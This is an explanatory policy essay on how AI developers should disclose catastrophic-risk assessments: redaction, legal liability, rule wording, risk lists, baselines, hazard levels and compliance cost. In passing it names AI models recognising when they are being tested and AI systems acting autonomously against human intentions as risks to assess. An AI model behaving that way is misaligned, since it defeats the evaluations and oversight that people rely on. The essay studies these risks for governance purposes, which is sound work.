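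Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor sees the unredacted documents, but the developer sends the state only a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The only outsider who has read the full explanation could therefore be an auditor hired by the developer. The act also exempts any unredacted report that does reach the state from public records requests.

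A few outsiders could read the full version under strict conditions. Rijo reports that under the EU's draft rules, companies would get access to the Commission's file only through outside advisers. Similarly, a regulator could let two or three vetted bank security specialists, for example, read an unredacted explanation about payment systems. The specialists could then say publicly whether the redactions were justified without revealing the redacted material, much as METR did for Anthropic's first sabotage report.

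Some parts of an explanation rarely need redacting. A developer can disclose, without helping an attacker, whether it has an internal estimate, how many reviewers objected and when it will try again.

### Can an honest answer be used in court?

If a developer writes "we don't know how often attackers could get past our monitoring", a victim's lawyer could cite the statement in a lawsuit to argue that the company knew about the gap and released the model anyway. State law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one, so the admission could also help to show that the harm was foreseeable.

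*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, warns that audit findings could become evidence in lawsuits and that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators". It advises developers to consider the role of legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers confidential. If developers took this advice too far, they might route their risk analysis through lawyers and give auditors as little as possible in writing.

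The existing laws protect honest mistakes to some extent. All three states ban misleading statements but exempt those that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. This exemption should protect a developer from state penalties if it carefully estimated a risk at 0.1% and turned out to be wrong, but not if it invented the figure. The exemption doesn't address victims' lawsuits for compensation under other laws, which SB 53 leaves in place.

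These rules make boilerplate the safest thing to write. A number or a specific claim about what the company tested can be misleading, but a stock explanation such as "the science is too immature for reliable estimates" is almost impossible to prove false.

The case for stronger protection is that even a small legal cost could discourage candour. In the earlier model, a careful explanation cost $300,000, and reviewers caught 30% of weak ones. With California's maximum penalty, a weak explanation would have an expected cost of:

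$20,000 + 30% × $1 million = $320,000

The careful explanation is only $20,000 cheaper than the weak one, so the company would write the weak one if admitting to gaps added more than that to its expected legal costs. A legislature could prevent this by shielding honest explanations from lawsuits or by raising the penalty for weak ones. With a $3 million penalty, the weak explanation would cost $920,000, and the company would still write the careful one unless admitting to gaps added more than $620,000. Higher penalties would also give the company more reason to invent numbers, unless reviewers checked those too.

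One argument against protection is that victims would lose some of their best evidence if a company's admission that it didn't understand a risk couldn't be used in court. A company that makes such an admission, releases the model and causes a disaster has arguably behaved worse than one that failed to notice the risk. The Commons committee lists inadequate liability and redress among the UK's ten gaps, so it would presumably resist making developers harder to sue. Protection might also achieve less than its supporters hope, because lawyers can often obtain a company's internal documents during a lawsuit, and a careful published explanation could help the company show that it took reasonable precautions.

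There is no good evidence yet on how much the fear of lawsuits affects what AI developers write, which is a reason to start with limited protection. A state could promise not to penalise a developer for an honest explanation that later proved wrong, as the good-faith exceptions largely do already, while leaving victims free to use the explanation in court. The developer should lose this protection if it had an internal estimate that it didn't disclose. That condition would give whoever wrote the 3% memo a good reason to come forward.

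## How should the rule be worded, and would a different rule do better?

A regulator can't easily punish a developer for hiding an internal estimate unless the rule defines an estimate. The two-part rule discussed so far leaves that open, along with who decides which risks to list and how long an explanation remains valid. A fuller draft might read:

1. The developer assesses in words every risk on the regulator's list and every other severe risk it finds, including the risk that its list is incomplete.
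2. For each risk, it publishes the probability of a stated harm over a stated period, or explains why it can't.
3. The explanation identifies which part of the calculation is missing, what the developer did to obtain it, and who could supply it.
4. The explanation includes estimates of the other parts, a plausible worst case, and the findings that would make the developer change its safeguards.
5. The explanation expires after 12 months, when the developer releases a more capable model, or when one of those findings occurs, whichever comes first.
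6. The person responsible for the risk and the executive who approves the release both sign the entry, and disclose whether the company holds an unpublished estimate.

### Who writes the list?

A developer that writes its own list of risks can avoid an awkward explanation by leaving a risk out, so a regulator should set a minimum list, as the EU Code does. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) would let a developer exclude a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. The developer would also have to justify and document the exclusion. This test is demanding, but it keeps a risk on the list while scientists disagree about it.

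The list also needs a minimum severity. The Frontier Act, the bill in the US House of Representatives, sets the minimum at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, much the same as California's. The proposed rule could borrow these figures but add up related incidents over a year, so that a thousand linked frauds would count. A distorted election may kill nobody and damage no property, so harmful manipulation might still fall short, and the regulator would have to list it by name.

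The regulator could write some of the scenarios too. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) describes a precedent from banking. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks designed the scenarios for their own stress tests. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve supplied standard scenarios, although banks could still use their own models to estimate the effects. An AI regulator could similarly ask every developer to assess the risk of the same 24-hour shutdown of a payment system. That would make the answers easier to compare, and no developer could understate the risk by assessing only one of twenty ways into the system.

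The entry for an incomplete list comes from *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a critique of company frameworks published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In it, Collman, Rogero and Brewer want developers to estimate the chance that they failed to anticipate or detect a dangerous capability. A developer could start with its own record. As an invented example, if 3 of its last 20 serious incidents involved something that wasn't on its list, it would have some idea of how much it tends to miss.

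### What counts as a number?

A range should count as an estimate if the developer gives reasons for both ends, and so should an upper limit such as "below 2% a year". A test score shouldn't count, and neither should a range of 0% to 100%.

A framework can describe severity in words instead of numbers if the scenario is specific. Campos and colleagues suggest this for the short term. Their example is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. With a limit like this, developers don't have to put a price on deaths.

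The estimate also needs a fixed baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes comparing a model with a standard set at one point in time from measuring only what the model adds to existing risk. The Forum warns that the second approach may allow "risk creep". If each of five successive models adds 10% to the existing risk, the total rises by 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), though every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. Developers could report both figures, but the one measured against the fixed baseline should be mandatory.

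### Which reasons are good enough?

A reason should excuse a developer from only the part of the calculation it affects. The table applies this to the reasons developers are most likely to give.

| Reason for giving no number | Good enough? | What the developer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has collected the data | Yes | Who could collect them, and what its own records show |
| Attackers will adapt | Only for the attackers' behaviour | Measured success rates for the model and its safeguards |
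| The model may recognise tests | Yes, until better tests exist | Findings from monitored real use |
| An estimate would cost too much | Only if the cost is high compared with the possible harm | The expected cost and a cheaper, rougher limit |
| Experts disagree | Not on its own | The range of their answers |
| People define the harm differently | No | An estimate for each main definition |
| The number would help attackers | Only for keeping it from the public | The full version, for the regulator |
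| The science is immature | Not on its own | The method it tried and where that method failed |

The explanation should also give readers something to use in place of the number. A plausible worst case helps if credible evidence supports it, such as a past event or an ability shown in testing. Without that evidence requirement, the developer would face the same problem as American agencies before 1986, when critics could always add another misfortune to the scenario.

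Indicators are useful because they link the assessment to a decision. Campos and colleagues pair a measure of how dangerous a model is with a measure of how well its safeguards work. If the danger passes a threshold, the safeguards have to meet a matching threshold, or development stops. Suppose a developer will tolerate 10 serious misuses a year and expects 10,000 attempts. If 20% of the attempts that get past the safeguards succeed, the safeguards can let through 0.5% of attempts:

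10,000 × 0.5% × 20% = 10

If a new model raises the success rate to 50%, the safeguards must let through no more than 0.2%. The weak point is the number of attempts, which the developer may not know. In that case, it could publish the required safeguards for 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 attempts, and see which number turns out to be closest.

### Expiry and signatures

A developer should be able to renew an explanation, but only by reporting what it has done since the last one. If its reason is that attackers adapt, the developer might renew indefinitely, as long as it remeasures the other parts of the risk each time. An expired explanation should count as a missing one. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) gives the bill's maximum penalty as $1 million per violation per day. At that rate, leaving an explanation out of date for 30 days could cost $30 million.

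Campos and colleagues would make one person, the "risk owner", responsible for managing each risk. That person knows the evidence but may not have the power to delay a release, so the executive who approves the release should sign the entry too. Investigators would then know whom to question, and a signatory who falsely denied that an internal estimate existed couldn't easily blame a colleague. Signatures don't make an entry accurate, though, and nervous signatories may ask lawyers to remove informative details.

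### A weak and a strong entry

Harmful manipulation is a good test of this wording, because developers can measure persuasion in experiments but know little about its effects on a whole country. Both of these entries are invented. A weak one might read:

> Our model could be used to influence people's opinions. We take this risk seriously and currently assess it as low. Persuasion is socially complex, and the science is not yet mature enough for reliable numerical estimates. We train our models to refuse harmful requests, monitor for misuse and consult outside experts. We will keep this assessment under review.

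A strong one might read:

> We considered a covert group that uses our model to change the result of a national election within a year of release. The group would need to get past our safeguards, run thousands of false accounts, keep voters talking and change enough votes in a close race.
>
> In our experiment with 4,000 adults, one conversation with the model led 6 in 100 people to switch candidates, compared with a control group. A month later, the effect was 2 in 100. We paid people to take part, so real voters may be harder to engage. Our safeguards stopped 460 of 500 attempts by testers to set up such a campaign. Last year we found 14 real campaigns, the largest of which reached about 40,000 people.
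>
> We give no probability because we don't know how many campaigns we missed. Social media companies hold data that would help. One has agreed to share its data by March 2027, and we will try to publish an estimate by June.
>
> As a plausible worst case, we assume a campaign 25 times larger than any we found, which would reach 1 million voters. If 2% of them switched between the two leading candidates, the gap between those candidates would change by up to 40,000 votes. Until we have an estimate, only customers whose identity we have checked can send bulk messages. If we confirm a campaign that reached 200,000 people, we will suspend bulk messaging.
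>
> Two of our six reviewers think this worst case is too mild, because voters also persuade their friends. We hold no unpublished estimate. This explanation expires on 30 June 2027, or earlier if we release a more capable model or confirm a campaign of that size.
>
> Signed: the head of manipulation risk; the chief executive

The strong entry gives readers enough detail to criticize it. They could point out that stopping 460 of 500 attempts means letting 8% through, so a group that made ten independent attempts would have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. They could ask why the experiment tested only one conversation when a real campaign might involve twenty. They could check in the summer whether the estimate had appeared. The entry covers only elections, so a gradual loss of trust in news or public institutions would need its own entry.

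The weak entry contains nothing an auditor could check, and it gives no basis for its one judgement, "low". A language model could generate either entry in seconds, but a fake version of the strong one would have to include made-up details of an experiment, 14 campaigns and an agreement with another company, all of which an auditor could check.

### Should numbers be compulsory?

Collman and colleagues would probably reject even the strong entry. They object to a passage in Anthropic's March 2025 policy, which left persuasion out of its commitments because the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood". They think a well-supported claim that the risk of catastrophe from super-persuasion is below some percentage would justify leaving it out, but a lack of understanding would not. They argue that developers should estimate every source of risk numerically, including unknown sources, even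 if they have to guess, and update the estimates as they learn more. Poorly understood risks would then have highly uncertain estimates.

This approach would show readers the total risk. Suppose that a developer's known risks add up to 0.3% a year and its guess for unknown risks is 1% (invented figures). Readers would see that further work on the known risks could remove less than a quarter of the total, because the guess makes up the rest. A list of separate explanations wouldn't show them that. Collman and colleagues expect people to dispute the figures, which they say is largely the point of publishing them.

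Older industries do use such numbers. Collman and colleagues say that NASA frequently publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would stop. The US aviation regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to one in 114,155 years of continuous flying. But 10,000 aircraft in the air at once would fly a billion hours in about 11 years. The industry can therefore eventually compare its record with the target, while AI developers have no comparable record for catastrophes.

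Nuclear engineers' work is a closer comparison, because they have to estimate the likelihood of accidents they have rarely or never seen. They draw event trees, which trace what happens after a fault such as a broken pipe as each safety system works or fails, and fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes. In an invented example, a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the main and backup pumps each fail 1 time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, all three failures coincide once in 10 million years. But if both pumps share a power supply that fails 1 time in 200, they coincide at least once in 200,000 years. An engineer who didn't notice the shared supply would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 50.

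The nuclear industry uses more than the number to protect against causes that nobody has noticed. Collman and colleagues write that plants can often recover from several unprecedented failures because their safety practices are so robust and redundant. A containment building, for instance, is meant to hold in radioactive material regardless of what caused the fuel to melt. This suggests that when an AI developer can't model a risk, it should add extra protection, such as the limit on bulk messages in the strong entry, whether or not it also publishes a guess.

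A serious weakness of compulsory numbers is that developers would have a strong incentive to publish reassuring guesses. Collman and colleagues suspect that developers avoid honest assessments because the results would discourage investors and alarm policymakers. Numbers should therefore be compulsory only where readers can compare them with something. The regulator's standard scenarios are the best candidates, because several developers would answer the same question, and any that gave an unusually low figure would have to defend it.

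A worthwhile seventh clause would ask developers to state a risk tolerance for every entry. Campos and colleagues think regulators should ideally set these tolerances through a democratic process, as in aviation, but want developers to publish their own until then. A tolerance is a decision rather than a measurement, so a lack of data doesn't excuse leaving it out. A developer that can't estimate the chance of a distorted election can still say whether it would accept a 1% chance of one.

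### Fewer risks, studied more closely

The Frontier Model Forum would instead concentrate effort on the risks for which its report finds frontier AI safety frameworks most valuable. Its criteria for these risks are nearly the same as OpenAI's for tracking a risk, except that the Forum doesn't require tests to be able to measure the risk. The Forum sees growing agreement that three areas qualify: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously against human intentions or rapidly improve themselves. Companies can handle other risks through their ordinary policies.

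There is a good case for keeping the list of risks short. General-purpose AI has so many uses that a list of its possible harms could go on indefinitely, and few people can assess the worst ones. If a biosecurity specialist spends a month on entries about minor risks, the assessment of biological weapons may suffer. A short list also makes it harder to hide an important entry among dozens of others.

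A developer can't apply some of these criteria without first assessing the risk. For example, it can't know that manipulation adds little to existing dangers until it has compared the model with human propagandists. The criteria also favour sudden harms, although a slow, irreversible one might qualify. A reasonable compromise is to require a page on every listed risk and a full entry for those that could meet the Forum's criteria. For the others, the developer would have to state on the page which criterion the risk failed and give the evidence.

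The Forum also observes that AI risk estimates are mostly qualitative because the field is more uncertain than established fields such as nuclear engineering. This is accurate, but too general to explain why any particular number is missing.

### Disclosing value judgements

The proposed rule requires reasons only when a developer doesn't publish a number, so a developer that does publish one wouldn't have to explain any questionable choices behind it. Martino Lena would address this with the public taxonomy she proposed in November 2026. The AI Office would list the points in a model's life at which a developer can't avoid a value judgement, perhaps following the stages of the EU Code from identifying risks to monitoring a released model. Developers would then record each decision and the principles behind it.

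She distinguishes three kinds of choice. Some look like technical methods, such as OpenAI's decision to count Astra's refusals as successes. Others involve concepts that better science can't settle, such as what counts as "harmful". The rest are corporate decisions, such as whether to give an outside institute access before release. The AI Office could compare developers on each choice. If four of them stopped testing after about 100 hours and one stopped after 10 (invented figures), the office would know to question the one that stopped early.

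Her proposal complements the rule more than it competes with it. The taxonomy would expose the choices behind a probability of 0.1%, but a developer could disclose all of its choices and still give readers no idea how large a risk was. She also considers fixed safety standards too optimistic because the technology changes so fast. Under her proposal, regulators would therefore specify where developers have to justify themselves but not what a good justification is, and the AI Office would still have no grounds to reject a bad one. A simple way to combine the two would be to attach a short list of the main judgements to every number published under the rule.

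### Government hazard levels

Several American proposals would have the government decide how dangerous a model is and what protection it needs. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It bases this approach on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. The agencies would publish the levels within six months, and federal examiners inside the companies would check whether safeguards matched the levels.

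Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants NIST to write measurable, risk-based standards and would bar the release of any covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets them (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups also asked for binding standards set by the government rather than the companies.

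The main advantage of hazard levels is that they are tied directly to precautions. A biosafety level specifies which precautions a laboratory must take without specifying the chance that a pathogen will escape. A government could likewise require stronger safeguards for a model like Astra while experts still disagreed about probabilities. Everyone would also use the same scale, whereas under the proposed rule two developers could write excellent explanations and adopt very different safeguards.

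Ayobami criticises terms in Meta's framework such as "significant uplift" as subjective, and shows how a regulator might instead define each level by tasks that a model can perform. In his illustration, a model at level 2 can set up basic cloud infrastructure for a standard web application without step-by-step help. At level 3 it can do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and at level 4 it can automate all AI research and development at a competitive cost. He would place a model at a level if it can perform any of that level's tasks, or one that is equally difficult or dangerous.

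The government would still have to work out how to measure these abilities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises one federal plan for relying on measurements that don't exist, since there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or even cyber and weapons capabilities. Under the plan, a federal centre would develop these methods later with the companies it would be measuring. The Institute expects the work to take years, so a six-month deadline looks optimistic, although a rough first version could improve with use.

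The proposed rule may be easier to pass than a stricter one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), which compares state bills up to June, finds that the strictest bills failed while modest ones that resembled industry practice became law. But Illinois made audits compulsory in July, and the break-ins disclosed over the summer have increased the pressure on Congress.

Harmful manipulation shows how differently the rules would work:

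| Rule | What readers would learn about harmful manipulation |
|---|---|
| Proposed rule | How it could happen, what the developer measured, and a probability or the reason for its absence |
| Compulsory numbers | A probability, perhaps with little behind it |
| A few severe risks | Possibly nothing, unless the developer considers the harm irreversible |
| Disclosure of value judgements | How the developer defines manipulation and why it stopped testing |
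| Government hazard levels | Nothing under the current framework, or a level if the government adds this risk |

Hazard levels and the proposed rule could work together. The levels would set minimum safeguards, and the written entries would help the government find out when a level was wrong.

### How much work would it take?

Suppose a developer lists six risks and writes two scenarios for each. It estimates probabilities for three of the twelve scenarios and explains why it gave no estimate for the other nine. The figures in the table are illustrative.

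| Task | Number | Hours each | Total hours | Total pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the scenario in words | 12 | 150 | 1,800 | 48 |
| Estimate a probability | 3 | 600 | 1,800 | 18 |
| Explain a missing probability | 9 | 100 | 900 | 18 |
| Review and sign | 12 | 20 | 240 | – |
| **Total** | | | **4,740** | **84** |

At 1,700 working hours a year, this would take one person about 2.8 years. If the developer released three more models that year and had to redo a third of the work for each, the total would double to about 5.6 staff-years. The first set of entries would be less than half as long as Anthropic's August risk report. A developer that already assesses its risks under the EU Code would have done much of the work anyway.

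The explanations account for only 19% of the hours, but their cost could be higher than that suggests. If each careful explanation cost $300,000, as in the earlier model of a company's incentives, nine would cost $2.7 million, or about 0.5% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. For a startup with 50 employees, 5.6 staff-years would be 11% of its workforce, which is a good reason to exempt small developers or let them share assessments of standard scenarios.

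Campos and colleagues point out that much of this work doesn't need a finished model. A developer can write scenarios, set its tolerance and choose indicators before or during training, then add test results before release. This would reduce delays, though not the hours of work required.

A safety team could still object that writing explanations takes time from more useful work. The people who can explain why a monitoring system's failure rate is uncertain are often the same people who could improve the system. If 900 hours of their time would halve the number of attacks that get through, spending those hours on nine explanations would be a poor use of them. The explanations could also become long and defensive once lawyers get involved, as American environmental reviews have.

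However, some of the work of preparing an entry is safety work. To complete the strong entry on manipulation, a developer would have to run an experiment, test its safeguards and ask another company for data. If it had already done these things, writing them up might take a few days; otherwise, the rule would have exposed a gap in its safety work.

The objection is strongest when no plausible estimate of the risk would change what the developer does. If it already plans to apply its strictest safeguards against biological weapons, and would release the model whether the remaining risk was 0.01% or 0.1%, a long explanation of why it can't choose between those figures is of little use. The rule should let the developer say so in a paragraph and name the level of risk at which it would cancel the release. In other cases, a limit of two pages per explanation would discourage padding. Developers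 could also reuse unchanged sections if they marked them as such, which would help readers find what is new.
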